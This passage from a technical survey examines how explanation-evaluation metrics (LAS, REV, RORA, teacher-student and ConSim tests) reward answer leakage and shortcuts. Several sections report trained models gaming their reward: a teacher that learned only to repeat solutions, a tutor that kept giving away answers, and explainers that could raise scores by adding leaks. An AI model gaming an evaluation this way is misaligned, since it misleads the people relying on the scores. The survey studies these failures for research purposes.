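For MT-RA on CommonsenseQA, the penalty reduced the share of leaking explanations from 85.58 to 75.21 per cent, but the simulator's accuracy with these explanations also fell, from 92.31 to 87.68 per cent. Of the four changes in LAS, only the improvement for MT-RE on SNLI was statistically significant. Even that may be due to chance in training, because training without the game gave a score of −10.08 with one random seed but better scores with the two others.

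A second version used reinforcement learning, with the simulator's probabilities as the reward. Training was unstable, and MT-RA's LAS on CommonsenseQA fell to −9.15.

### Comparing the simulator with people

Three of the researchers acted as simulators for 600 cases to check whether T5 is a fair substitute for a human reader. For each case, one person saw only the input, another only the explanation, and the third both, for a total of 1,800 predictions. The cases included human and ST-RA explanations from both datasets.

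Human and T5 judgments of whether an explanation leaked matched in 468 of the 600 cases, or 78 per cent. Most of the disagreements were leaks that T5 missed. Of the 214 explanations that T5 classified as non-leaking, 87 revealed the answer to a person. T5 may have missed these leaks because its training on CommonsenseQA gave no weight to examples with only an explanation, although its leakage classifications depended on such examples.

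Agreement between T5 and people was weaker on whether an explanation helped (rank correlation 0.29) than on leakage (0.53). When T5 was right only with the explanation, people were also right only with it in 31 per cent of cases. In 65 per cent, the explanation made no difference to people, often because they could already guess the answer from the input.

Hase and colleagues then asked crowd workers to rate, from one to five, how well explanations supported the chosen answer. After removing careless raters, they had 902 responses. Explanations that helped the simulator did not get clearly higher ratings than those that made no difference.

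The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked. In a regression that also included the simulator's other two predictions, leaking raised the rating by 0.21 points on CommonsenseQA and 0.27 on SNLI. Raters were instructed to give low scores to explanations that only repeated the answer, so they may have preferred leaking explanations because good reasons often reveal their conclusion. Because of this preference, high human ratings cannot show that an explainer has avoided leakage.

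### What a bare restatement earns

In the worked example, the 90 leaking explanations raised accuracy from 80 to 100 per cent. If every one of them had read "The answer is B", with the right letter each time, the result would have been the same. A simulator that can read the answer is always right, so a set of bare restatements earns:

LAS₁ = 1 − accuracy from the input alone

This is also the highest possible score in the leaking group, since accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent. A genuine reason can therefore score no higher than a restatement there.

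The causal argument fails here because the simulator is given a leaking explanation in one condition and no explanation in the other. Subtracting one accuracy from the other therefore leaves the effect of the leak in the result. To isolate the content, one could compare a leaking explanation with a plain statement of the same answer, which is close to what a later measure, *REV* (2022), does.

An example from CommonsenseQA illustrates the fault. John finds his old water hose near his car, and the question is where he found it. ST-RA generated the explanation "garage is the only place where you can find old water hoses". This claim is false, and its only useful content is the answer. But the simulator guessed wrong without the explanation and right with it, so the explanation received the maximum score of 1. With human simulators it scored 0, because they did not need it to guess correctly.

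Hase and colleagues tested a finer division. They adjusted T5's probabilities to make them more reliable, sorted explanations into between 2 and 100 levels of leakage, and found that LAS typically changed by less than one point. This suggests that two groups were not too coarse. But at every level, LAS still compares the simulator's accuracy with and without the explanation, so a finer division doesn't remove the reward for restating the answer.

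Adding leaks can even raise the score. In the worked example, suppose that one of the ten non-leaking explanations turned a correct guess into a wrong one and the other nine made no difference. The simulator is then wrong in six of the ten cases. If the explainer adds the answer to those six explanations, they move to the leaking group, where correct guesses now rise from 73 to 96 out of 96, a gain of 24 points. The four remaining non-leaking explanations have a gain of zero. LAS rises from 5 to 12 points because the explainer stated the answer more often.

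### When almost everything leaks

Equal weighting makes each explanation in the smaller group count for more. If 97 per cent of explanations leak, as on SNLI, one non-leaking explanation counts as much as about 32 leaking ones. In the worked example, two more correct predictions in the non-leaking group would raise the plain gain from 17 to 19 points but LAS from 5 to 15.

On the 9,842 cases in SNLI's development set, MT-RA's LAS was 2.70 ± 8.59 points. An ordinary accuracy measured on that many cases would have a margin of at most one point. The wide interval suggests that MT-RA wrote perhaps only a few dozen non-leaking explanations, which determined half of its score.

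Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) criticized LAS in *Evaluating Explanations*. They noted that the score is undefined if every explanation leaks, because one of the two groups it averages over is then empty. They also argued that LAS would be high if all but one explanation trivially leaked, contrary to its purpose. More generally, they found it unclear how averaging over the two groups solves the leakage problem.

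LAS is more erratic than Pruthi and colleagues suggest when only one explanation is non-leaking. Suppose the simulator gets 80 per cent of the leaking cases right from the input alone, and their explanations only restate the answer. LAS₁ is then 20 points. If the non-leaking explanation corrects a wrong guess, LAS is (20 + 100) / 2 = 60. If it makes no difference, LAS is 10, and if it spoils a correct guess, LAS is −40.

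### Tests with empty explanations

In *RORA*, which introduces a measure of their own, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested LAS on explanations they knew to be empty. They used CommonsenseQA with a newer set of human explanations called ECQA. The empty explanations either stated the answer alone, as in "The answer is Rio de Janeiro", or combined the question and the answer into one sentence. For comparison, they also calculated a plain gain in accuracy against the correct answers, without dividing the explanations into groups. The figures below are in percentage points.

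| Explanation | Plain gain | LAS |
|---|---|---|
| Human reasons | 42.5 | 36.5 |
| Human reasons followed by the answer | 43.2 | 37.3 |
| Question and answer combined | 40.2 | 42.5 |
| Answer alone | 43.2 | 50.6 |

LAS scored explanations that stated only the answer 14 points above human-written reasons, although their unadjusted gains were nearly equal. The adjustment therefore made the ranking worse. LAS would be undefined if all the answer-only explanations had counted as leaking, so the simulator must have failed to recover the answer from some of them, even though they contained nothing else. Those explanations formed the non-leaking group, which made up half of the score.

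On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, explanations that combined the question and answer scored 13.1 points, while the relevant facts collected by people scored 2.4. The simulator classified every bare answer on this dataset as a leak, so LAS was undefined, a problem that Pruthi and colleagues had warned about.

Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, found a similar reversal with a version of SNLI that replaces the first sentence with a photograph. They trained one model to write explanations from the photograph, the remaining sentence and the label, and others to write them from only one of these.

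| What the writer received | LAS |
|---|---|
| Photograph, sentence and label | 4.7 |
| Label only | 6.8 |
| Sentence only | −3.5 |
| Photograph only | −6.3 |

A writer given only the label cannot say anything relevant about the photograph or the sentence, yet its explanations scored highest. It beat the full writer by only 2.1 points, and Sia and colleagues give no margin of error, but a measure of useful content should have put it far behind. The label evidently mattered most, and an explanation's grammar can be enough to reveal it. Sia and colleagues note that "A is a B" usually goes with an implication and "A is not a B" with a contradiction.

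They also object that using a different simulator can change the score even when the model and its explanations stay the same. The results with RoBERTa are consistent with this, although for ST-RE and ST-RA the explained model changed along with the simulator.

### Responses and continued use

Hase's later work discusses leakage and keeps the idea behind LAS. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) warn against giving a model human explanations of the cases it has to predict. Such explanations tend to reveal the label, so the model may seem to have improved when a person has in effect done the labelling. Their method instead gives the model explanations of earlier cases. In a survey of interpretability research from the same year, Hase and Shen still describe the grouping in LAS as a causal control for trivial explanations. They also write that work on written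 explanations has "basic unsolved problems in methodology and evaluation".

Other researchers continued to recommend or use LAS. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) reports that generated explanations lowered a simulator's accuracy from 57.0 to 43.9 per cent in one test, and suggests that LAS might have been a better measure than this difference in accuracy. *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?* (2024) applies LAS to the reasoning that language models write when prompted, on the grounds that it accounts for leakage.

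### Hiding the explanation during the test

Pruthi and colleagues avoid the need for an adjustment by removing explanations from the test. A student model learns to imitate a teacher model from examples that include the teacher's outputs and explanations, then predicts the teacher's outputs for new inputs without explanations. An explanation that only states the teacher's output doesn't help the student, because the training examples already include that output. The design resembles Hase and Bansal's study with undergraduates, but a student model can learn from thousands of examples instead of a few dozen.

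To test this protection, Pruthi and colleagues used a code that highlights the first 10 per cent of a film review's words if the teacher's prediction is positive and the next 10 per cent if it is negative. Anyone who saw the highlights during the test could decode every prediction. In the student test, however, a BERT student trained on 1,000 reviews agreed with the teacher 91.5 per cent of the time without explanations but only 82.8 per cent with the code. Highlights based on the teacher's attention weights raised agreement to 93.9 per cent.

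With the code, one smaller student's agreement rose from 71.1 to 77.4 per cent after 4,000 reviews. Most of that gain probably came from the extra training task, since random highlights raised agreement to 75.8 per cent.

These experiments used highlighted words, and Pruthi and colleagues left the comparison of written explanations to future work. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the approach to written explanations of a question-answering model and compares it with a test in which a judge sees the explanation while predicting. The two tests correlated weakly or negatively for feature attributions turned into sentences with a template. Explanations that helped the judge predict a particular case did not reliably help a student learn how the model behaves.

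## Measuring what a written explanation adds beyond the answer

LAS can reward an explanation that only states the answer. Two later measures, REV (2022) and RORA (2024), try to discount the answer and score what remains. Jiang and colleagues, who introduced RORA, give the example question "Could Chuck Norris ride a horse?", for which the correct label is True. Three possible explanations are:

- a restatement: "The answer is True."
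- a paraphrase: "Chuck Norris could ride a horse."
- a reason: "Chuck Norris is a person. Horses are bigger than people. People can ride horses."

Only the third says anything about why the answer is True.

### Information that a model can use

REV and RORA both build on conditional V-information. Ordinary mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, for whom an encrypted message is as informative as a plain one. V-information counts only what a chosen family of models, V, can extract, for example all the versions of one language model that training could produce. Let Y be the label, R the explanation and B some background text. Then:

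H_V(Y | B) = lowest average of −ln f(y | b) for any model f in V

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | R, B)

The first line is the uncertainty about the label that remains when the best model in the family is given B. The second is how much this uncertainty falls when the model is also given the explanation.

The score depends on the choice of B. Suppose B is the question, and a model given B assigns equal probability to True and False. Its uncertainty is ln 2 = 0.69. An explanation that restates the answer removes all of this uncertainty and scores 0.69, the maximum. An explanation that gives a reason and raises the probability of True to 80 per cent scores 0.69 + ln 0.8 = 0.47.

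### REV and the vacuous rationale

*REV* therefore uses a different background text, the vacuous rationale, which joins the question and the answer in one sentence and adds nothing else. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?", it is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." A language model writes these sentences automatically. If b is the vacuous rationale and r the explanation under test, the score is:

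REV = ln g(y | r, b) − ln g′(y | b)

The evaluators g and g′ are two copies of T5-Large, trained separately on human explanations and correct labels. A positive score means the explanation supports the label with new information, and a score of zero means it adds nothing to the vacuous sentence. A negative score means the explanation counts against the label.

In the Chuck Norris example, the paraphrase is the vacuous rationale, so it should score about zero. On ECQA, the commonsense questions with newer human explanations, REV gave vacuous rationales low scores, while LAS and the plain accuracy gain gave them high ones. REV also ranked explanations from four sources in the same order as crowd workers did on 230 questions, whereas LAS and the plain accuracy gain reversed the bottom two.

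Some near-restatements still scored very well. One question asks what you might do plenty of when you watch a film with friends, and the answer is "have fun". A model's explanation repeated the question and ended "you might do plenty of fun". It scored 1.47, while human explanations on ECQA averaged 0.79. In another test, experimenters altered a model's input until it gave "backache" as the result of a day's housework. The model's explanation, that backache means being unable to move backwards or forwards in a straight line, scored 1.33.

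Jiang and colleagues found that an explanation that only restated the question scored 0.436, probably because REV's evaluators are never given the question. An evaluator given only the sentence about mushrooms has to infer which part is the label. The question indicates that the label is a place, so restating it helps the evaluator without explaining anything.

Yes-or-no questions cause the opposite problem. The evaluator can infer that the label is True from "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" alone, so adding a reason removes almost no further uncertainty.

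### How RORA trains an evaluator to ignore leaks

RORA uses the question as background and tries to remove the leaking parts of the explanation instead. It has three stages.

1. A small model learns to predict the label from the explanation alone. An attribution method measures how much each word contributes, averaged over the dataset, and RORA marks the words above a threshold as leaks. Jiang and colleagues chose a very simple model because it should pick up shortcuts such as "True" but be unable to follow an argument.
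2. A language model rewrites the marked words once for each possible label. The restatement becomes "The answer is True" in one version of the dataset and "The answer is False" in another. The question and the correct label stay the same.
3. An evaluator learns to predict the correct label from the question and explanation in all versions of the dataset. A penalty discourages it from using anything whose relation to the label changes between versions.

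The objective in the third stage is called invariant risk minimization. If Lₑ is the evaluator's loss on version e, then:

total loss = Σₑ [ Lₑ + λ (dLₑ/dw at w = 1)² ]

The number w scales the evaluator's raw scores, making its predictions more or less confident. If the derivative is zero, no such change would reduce the loss. The penalty therefore favors a single evaluator whose confidence is right in every version.

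Suppose half of the correct labels are True, and every explanation in one version reads "The answer is True". An evaluator that gives True a probability of 90 per cent because of this sentence has a loss of 1.20 and a derivative of 0.88. With λ = 10, the value Jiang and colleagues used, the penalty is about 7.7. An evaluator that is unaffected by the sentence and gives True a probability of 50 per cent has a loss of 0.69 and no penalty.

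The final score uses the original, unedited explanations:

RORA = average of [ ln p(y | question, explanation) − ln p(y | question) ]

The second probability comes from a model trained on questions alone.

Deleting the marked words can also leak the answer through the gaps left behind, although it would be simpler. English puts "not" after an auxiliary verb, so a gap before the main verb, together with a mismatch in tense, suggests a missing negation. Jiang and colleagues found in pilot experiments that models use such clues, much as predictors learn from which features a mask hides.

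### Tests with planted answers

Jiang and colleagues scored all three kinds of explanation on StrategyQA, the dataset of yes-or-no questions. They also scored the human-collected facts with the bare answer added, which should leave the score almost unchanged if the measure is good. The table gives averages over the test set. "Information given the question" is RORA without its three protective stages.

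| Explanation | Gain in accuracy (points) | LAS (points) | Information given the question | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | 40.6 | undefined | 0.673 | 0.147 | 0.038 |
| Paraphrase | 37.6 | 13.1 | 0.505 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| Facts | 13.8 | 2.4 | 0.121 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Facts plus answer | 40.6 | undefined | 0.673 | 0.145 | 0.119 |

Only RORA ranks both sets of facts above the restatement and the paraphrase. REV ranks the bare answer first, apparently because the vacuous sentences leave little uncertainty. If stating the answer makes the evaluator certain, they leave only about 0.15, compared with 0.67 for the question alone.

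The gap in RORA's scores widened when Jiang and colleagues replaced the T5 evaluators with DeBERTa, a stronger classifier, with the facts scoring 0.381 and the restatement 0.024. On ECQA, human reasons scored 1.30 and bare answers 0.025, but paraphrases still scored 0.325, close to the 0.398 for CoS-E, an older set of human explanations with known quality problems. REV also ranked the planted explanations correctly on ECQA, where the answers are phrases rather than True or False.

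RORA's settings affect how well it works. Lowering the threshold for marking words from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced the score for paraphrases to about zero. Raising λ from 1 to 20 made the scores for facts with and without the answer converge, but values above 100 pushed all scores towards zero. The method gave sensible rankings over a fairly wide range between these extremes.

Crowd workers also rated explanations from four language models for 229 questions, on a scale that rewarded information beyond the question and answer. RORA ranked the four models in the same order as the workers, from GPT-4 down to Flan-T5 Large, whereas REV ranked Flan-T5 Large first. The plain gain in accuracy also gave the workers' order, so this result is weak evidence for the steps RORA adds. For individual explanations, RORA's correlation with the ratings was 0.36, against 0.05 for REV. This is a clear improvement,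 but RORA's scores still account for only about 13 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

### When a reason implies the answer

The facts that Chuck Norris is a person and that people can ride horses settle whether he can ride a horse. A measure that treated everything predictive as leakage would have to delete both facts, so it would give a conclusive reason a score of zero. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that leaks and reasons are "deeply entangled" in ordinary language. RORA separates them by simplicity, counting anything the small model can use as a leak.

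This rule can mark a real reason as a leak or miss an actual leak. Suppose most explanations of refused loans mention missed payments. The small model would learn the connection, and RORA would mark the phrase as a leak even if missed payments were the real reason. The small model could also miss a leak in wording it had rarely seen, such as "the affirmative is correct". Training an explainer to raise its RORA score would favor such wording.

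On StrategyQA, RORA's protective stages reduced the score for the human-collected facts only from 0.121 to 0.115, so they preserved nearly all of that evidence. They reduced the score for GPT-4's explanations from 0.501 to 0.283. Some of the lost information was surely leakage, but some may have been reasons that were easy to recognize, which makes the rule hard to check.

Recent work faces the same difficulty with reasoning traces, the long texts that current language models write before answering, because a trace normally ends by reaching the answer. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) scores each step by how much it reduces uncertainty about the correct answer, given the question and the earlier steps. A step that only stated the answer would get credit for removing all the remaining uncertainty, as the restatement does when B is the question.

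Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether stated answers explained their scores for reasoning traces. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models, gave weaker models increasingly long portions of each trace, and measured how often the weaker models could finish the problem. They then repeated the scoring using only the portions before the correct answer first appeared. The two rankings of the 12 models had an average correlation of 0.839, so stated answers did not account for most of the differences between models. The check cannot remove a step that implies the answer without stating it, and arguably it should not, since such a step may be central to the reasoning.

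Another option is to report leakage separately instead of subtracting it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) records whether any step openly states a conclusion and measures how much information the reasoning adds. Conclusions stated midway strongly influenced both the later steps and the final answer. A stated answer in a trace can therefore be both a leak and part of how the model reached its output.

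### Taking the explanation away

The teacher-student test of Pruthi and colleagues does not need to separate the reason from the answer, because the student has no explanations when it is tested. If A is the share of new inputs on which student and teacher agree, then:

benefit = A(student trained with explanations) − A(student trained without)

Pruthi and colleagues compare this to studying a university admissions committee's past decisions. A letter that says "We received far too many applications" does not help a future applicant predict who will get in. The Chuck Norris restatement and paraphrase do not help either. The reason might help with a later question about whether someone could ride a camel. But a good reason could get no credit if it applied to only one case.

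An explanation could still help a student without explaining the teacher's answers. Pruthi and colleagues point out that an explanation could contain all of the teacher's weights, which the student could copy to imitate the teacher perfectly. They guard against this by allowing only human-readable formats and by using students whose architectures differ from the teacher's.

Explanations may also teach the student about the subject rather than about the teacher. If the teacher is usually right, a student who knows more facts can predict its answers better. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* provides evidence of this from a related test, in which a judge sees one answer and its explanation, then predicts the model's answer to another question about the same passage. Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 percentage points and predictions of other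 models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, so most of the benefit came from information that was not specific to Llama 3.

The size of the benefit also depends on how the student learns. With 600 film reviews that people had highlighted, one training method raised a student's accuracy from 75.5 to 81.5 per cent, while another resulted in 75.2. When explanation methods were ranked using different students and training methods, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.52. In a trial with 30 people as students, those who had studied random highlights did best, at 75 per cent, but the differences were not statistically significant.

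### Rewarding a teacher for what the student learns

Two recent projects use a student's performance to train language models that explain or tutor. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, gave a teacher model both a problem and its solution and trained it to write the steps between them. Leaving out terms for the single worst word, the reward is:

reward = average ln p(solution | question, explanation) − λ × KL(teacher ‖ student)

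The first part rises when the explanation increases the probability that a student model assigns to the solution. The second compares the teacher's predictions for each word of the explanation, given the solution, with the student's predictions, given only the question. It penalizes leaps that the student could not have predicted.

Without the second part of the reward, the teacher learned only to repeat the solution. Cetin and colleagues then trained new students on its explanations and tested them on unseen problems in mathematics and science. These students averaged 34.1 per cent, below the 39.2 per cent the model scored before any training. Students of a teacher trained with the full reward averaged 49.5 per cent. The first part of the reward alone therefore encouraged leakage, which was detectable from the students' scores on new problems.

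The penalty suits long solutions better than short answers. If the student is undecided between True and False, stating "True" incurs a penalty of at most about ln 2 = 0.69 for that word, before weighting. The penalty also applies to a genuine insight the student would not have expected.

*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) makes the hidden-explanation test part of the reward. The tutor discusses a mathematics problem with a student model. The student then attempts a variant with different numbers or a different story, and can see its own messages from the conversation but not the tutor's. The reward depends on how much better the student does than before the conversation.

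Stating the solution no longer raises this reward, but the tutor still stated it in 61 per cent of conversations. The share fell to 31 per cent when training also penalized conversations in which a separate language model judged that the tutor had given away the solution or made a false statement. The student's gain was almost the same, at 0.23 of the possible improvement without the penalty and 0.25 with it. Macina and colleagues conclude that training does not remove a behaviour that does not lower the reward. They ran this comparison only once, with a small tutor model.

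Even when the tutor's words are hidden from the test, they can still reach it if the student copies them into its own replies. The variant uses different numbers, so a copied answer would be useless, but a copied method would still work. The student model improved about as much when it copied the solution as when it worked it out, so its score could not show whether the tutor had explained anything.

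## Hidden class names and explanations that reveal them

Pruthi and colleagues' hidden-explanation test prevents an explanation from restating the answer to a test case. But an explanation can still reveal information that applies to every case, such as what the classes are. In September 2026, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues showed in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that such leaks can determine which explanation method scores best. They re-examined ConSim, in which a language model studies a classifier with the help of explanations and then predicts its outputs on new inputs.

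### How ConSim works

Poché, Jacovi and colleagues designed the test in *ConSim* (2025) for concept-based explanations, which describe a classifier through recurring patterns in its internal state, called concepts. A method first extracts the concepts. In the simplest version, it labels each one with the five words that activate it most, then measures how much it contributes to each class. For a classifier that assigns occupations to short biographies, one concept had the label "surgeon, neurosurgery, surgery, surgeons, surgical" and counted towards the class "surgeon".

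The simulator, a language model, goes through three phases:

1. It reads a description of the task, sometimes with the most important concepts for each class.
2. It sees 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with the concepts that contributed to each output.
3. It predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts, without explanations.

The score is the share of outputs it predicts correctly. There are five types of prompt, named here as in the 2026 paper.

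| Prompt | Concepts for each class | Examples with outputs | Concepts for each example |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | No | No | No |
| C1 | Yes | No | No |
| B2 | No | Yes | No |
| C2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| C3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

B1 is the baseline for C1, and B2 is the baseline for C2 and C3. Like the input-only prediction in LAS, the baselines show how well the simulator does without explanations.

The classifier labels 20 of the 40 texts correctly and 20 wrongly. As in Hase and Bansal's tests with undergraduates, this balance is meant to stop a simulator from succeeding just by giving the correct labels.

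### Solving the task instead

Let e be the share of test texts that the classifier gets wrong, a the share of its correct outputs that the simulator predicts, and b the share of its errors that the simulator predicts. Then:

score = (1 − e)a + eb

A simulator that always gives the correct label has a = 1 and b = 0, so it scores 0.5 on average on the balanced sample. Yet Poché, Jourdan and colleagues found scores above 0.7 with prompt B1, which contains no examples or explanations. To score 0.7, a simulator has to predict at least 40 per cent of the classifier's errors, even though B1 contains no information about how the classifier behaves.

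One likely reason is that the simulator and the classifier find the same texts difficult and make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choices. The classifiers in ConSim are often smaller models trained for one task, so their overlap with the simulator may differ. People can also do well on a balanced sample without explanations. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, undergraduates who had seen 16 examples correctly predicted 69.7 per cent of the outputs before they saw any explanations.

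On IMDB film reviews, the simulators matched the classifier only 45 to 53 per cent of the time. With prompts B1 and C1, more than 90 per cent of their answers matched the true labels. The simulators were evidently classifying each review as positive or negative instead of predicting the classifier's output.

Poché and colleagues had already noticed the problem in the original *ConSim* experiments. With real class names, explanations did not clearly change the scores of GPT-4o-mini, their main simulator. They suggested that the model was ignoring the concepts and taking a shortcut.

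*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao et al., 2023) distinguishes two ways a language model can use examples: to recognize a task it already knows, or to learn a new relation between inputs and labels. In the paper's experiments, even small models could recognize tasks, but learning new relations improved with model size and the number of examples. A simulator that sees the class names "surgeon" and "dentist" can give plausible answers just by recognizing the task, but it has to learn a new relation to predict where a particular classifier confuses the two.

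Small models may also change their answers little after seeing examples, depending on the task. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight correctly labelled examples. On one set of film-review sentences, 89.8 per cent of its answers were the same as without examples. When the task was to judge whether two questions were paraphrases, only 34.9 per cent stayed the same.

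### Small gains and one reversal

The 2026 experiments used six datasets: biographies labelled by occupation (BIOS), news articles labelled by topic (AG News), two sets of short texts labelled by emotion, and two sets of film reviews. BIOS and one of the emotion datasets have 28 classes each, so the experimenters tested groups of three classes that the classifier often confused, such as dentist, physician and surgeon. They repeated each test with 50 random samples of texts.

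They also added two other families of explanation to the learning examples, feature attributions and free-text rationales. To compare the families, they used the top-ranked method from each. These were LIME for attributions, a small Qwen model for rationales, and a sparse autoencoder for concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents the classifier's state with a few active patterns at a time.

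The table shows how scores with explanations compared with the matching baselines for four simulators. "Higher" and "lower" refer to statistically significant differences.

| Simulator | Concepts (C1, C2, C3) | Attributions | Rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Higher in all three | Higher | No clear difference |
| Gemma-4-12B | Higher in C1 and C3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
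| Phi-4 | Higher in all three | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Lower in C2 and C3 | Lower | Lower |

For the first three simulators, average scores were around 0.64 to 0.68, and concepts generally added one to three percentage points. In a test of 20 texts, one prediction changes the score by five points, so the typical gain was less than one extra correct prediction per test.

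Llama-3.1-8B did best with examples alone, and most explanations lowered its score. These results could reflect a failure of the simulator, since Poché, Jourdan and colleagues note that Llama was the weakest of the four. Still, an experimenter who used only Llama would have concluded that explanations are harmful, while one who used only Phi-4 would have concluded that concepts help.

Methods within the same family also differed little. With Qwen as the simulator, the sparse autoencoder led the other concept methods by 1.3 to 1.8 points. LIME led the other attribution methods by at most 0.4 points, and no difference between attribution methods was statistically significant.

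### A name for Class_0

To counter task-solving, the original ConSim experiments replaced the class names with neutral labels. For example, "Surgeon" became "Class_0", both in the examples and in the answers the simulator had to give. With this change, explanations clearly improved GPT-4o-mini's scores, which seemed to show that the model was now using them.

However, anonymization also hides which label stands for which class, so an explanation can help just by revealing this. To measure the effect, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues built a baseline called classes-as-concepts, which uses the class names as the concepts. The explanation for Class_0, for example, is the word "surgeon". This identifies the class but doesn't explain why the classifier chooses it.

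The table gives the baseline's average advantage with Qwen as the simulator, in percentage points.

| Class names | Advantage over no explanation | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.2 (not significant) | Lower middle |
| Anonymized | 13.8 | First |

With anonymized names, classes-as-concepts beat every concept method tested, including the sparse autoencoder by 2.2 points. By subtraction, the sparse autoencoder gained about 11.6 points over no explanation, far more than it usually did with visible names. Much of this gain may have come from revealing the names, since classes-as-concepts did only that and gained even more. The simulator may also have used the concepts more when it could not rely on familiar names. The comparison does not separate these two effects.

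Suppose a simulator would score 0.7 on a two-class task if it knew which of Class_0 and Class_1 meant "positive". If it gets them the wrong way round, every right prediction becomes wrong and vice versa, so it scores 0.3. Guessing which is which gives an average of 0.5, so revealing the names raises the average score by 0.2.

The balanced sample makes it difficult for the simulator to infer the names from the 20 examples. If the classifier mislabels half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, each label appears equally often on both kinds of review. The simulator would then have to detect that one set of labels fits clear-cut reviews better. With three classes, the examples are more informative because the errors can be divided between two wrong labels.

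This leak differs from an explanation that states a single prediction. A simulator told that "Class_0 means surgeon" still has to read each biography and decide whether the classifier will assign it to Class_0. But the information applies to every test text, so hiding explanations during the test does not remove its effect. The information is also true and useful for understanding the classifier's output. The score is misleading because a real user would normally know the class names already, and the experimenter hid them only to make the test harder.

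### Why deleting the names would not suffice

An obvious fix is to delete class names from the explanations. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes such a filter for image classifiers that base their decisions on named concepts. It was meant to prevent empty explanations such as "a cat because it is a cat". For CIFAR-10, the filter removed ten concepts, including "a car", "cars" and "vehicle", but the strongest remaining concepts for the class "automobile" included "four wheels" and "a steering wheel". Anyone who saw these next to an anonymized label could tell which class it was.

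The same would happen with the biographies. Without "surgeon" and "surgeons", the concept quoted earlier would still contain "neurosurgery", "surgery" and "surgical". In the 2026 experiments, the sparse autoencoder's main concept for dentists included "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". An experimenter could delete these words too, but the classifier may use mentions of teeth to recognize dentists. A filter strict enough to remove the leak would therefore also remove correct explanations. RORA has a similar difficulty with reasons that imply the answer.

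Another option is to tell the simulator what each label means in every condition, including the baseline. Revealing the names would then no longer raise an explanation's score, but the simulator could again solve the task directly, as it did before anonymization.

### Recommendations for automated tests

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues recommend including more of the classifier's errors in the test, because these show how it differs from a model that simply solves the task. Under the formula above, if 80 per cent of the test texts are errors, always giving the correct label scores only 0.2. An explanation that raises the share of errors predicted correctly from 50 to 60 per cent adds 0.08 to the score, compared with 0.05 on a balanced sample.

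With two classes, however, this could create another shortcut. A simulator that always gave the opposite of the correct label would score 0.8, and the examples might teach it to do so. Krishna Kumar's results suggest that small models would follow such examples only partly. After eight examples with reversed labels, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the reversed label for 52.6 per cent of the film-review sentences. A simulator that is better at learning new relations might follow them more closely. A baseline that always reverses the correct label would show what score the shortcut alone can produce.

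They also recommend including a baseline that only leaks the labels, such as classes-as-concepts. If a method does not beat this baseline on anonymized classes, its score is not evidence that it explains the classifier's decisions. Its explanations may still contain useful information, but the test cannot distinguish that information from hints about the class names, so the baseline detects the problem without correcting the score.

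Their other recommendations concern how to run and report the tests:

- use several simulators, favour the more capable ones and report each one's results separately
- repeat the test with enough random selections of texts for the estimates to be stable
- report the size of each difference as well as its statistical significance
- choose new or difficult tasks that a simulator cannot easily solve from what it already knows

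An earlier benchmark, *ALMANACS* (2023), tried something like the last of these. It used unusual scenarios designed to bring out behaviour specific to the model under study, and a language model predicted that behaviour with the help of explanations. On average, none of the four kinds of explanation tested made the predictions more accurate than they were with no explanation. Unfamiliar tasks can make it harder to score well by guessing, but they do not ensure that explanations help.

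### How strong is the evidence for a shortcut?

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues present the shortcut as a hypothesis. The results on film reviews support it most directly, because there the simulators followed the true labels and largely missed the classifier's errors. Across all datasets, a simulator's answers under different prompts agreed 77 to 90 per cent of the time, even when one prompt was B1. This suggests that examples and explanations changed relatively few answers.

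The researchers acknowledge that such agreement does not prove that the simulators ignored the explanations. A simulator could use an explanation that supports the answer it would have given anyway. The explanations may also have contained little information about the classifier's mistakes, or the simulators may have been unable to apply it. Testing the simulators with an explanation known to describe those mistakes correctly would help separate these possibilities. If scores rose sharply, that would suggest the earlier gains were small because the explanations were poor, not because the simulators ignored them.

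The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step before answering, so stronger models might behave differently. They might be better at learning a classifier's habits from examples, but they would also be better at solving the original task. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) found that even the much larger GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 struggled to predict students' wrong answers to mathematics questions. Another model in the study solved 74.1 per cent of the questions but simulated students with only 40.6 per cent accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate language models tend to share more of their errors. A stronger simulator might therefore predict more of a classifier's mistakes without using the explanations, particularly if the classifier is also a capable language model.

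## Training explanations to predict behaviour on other inputs

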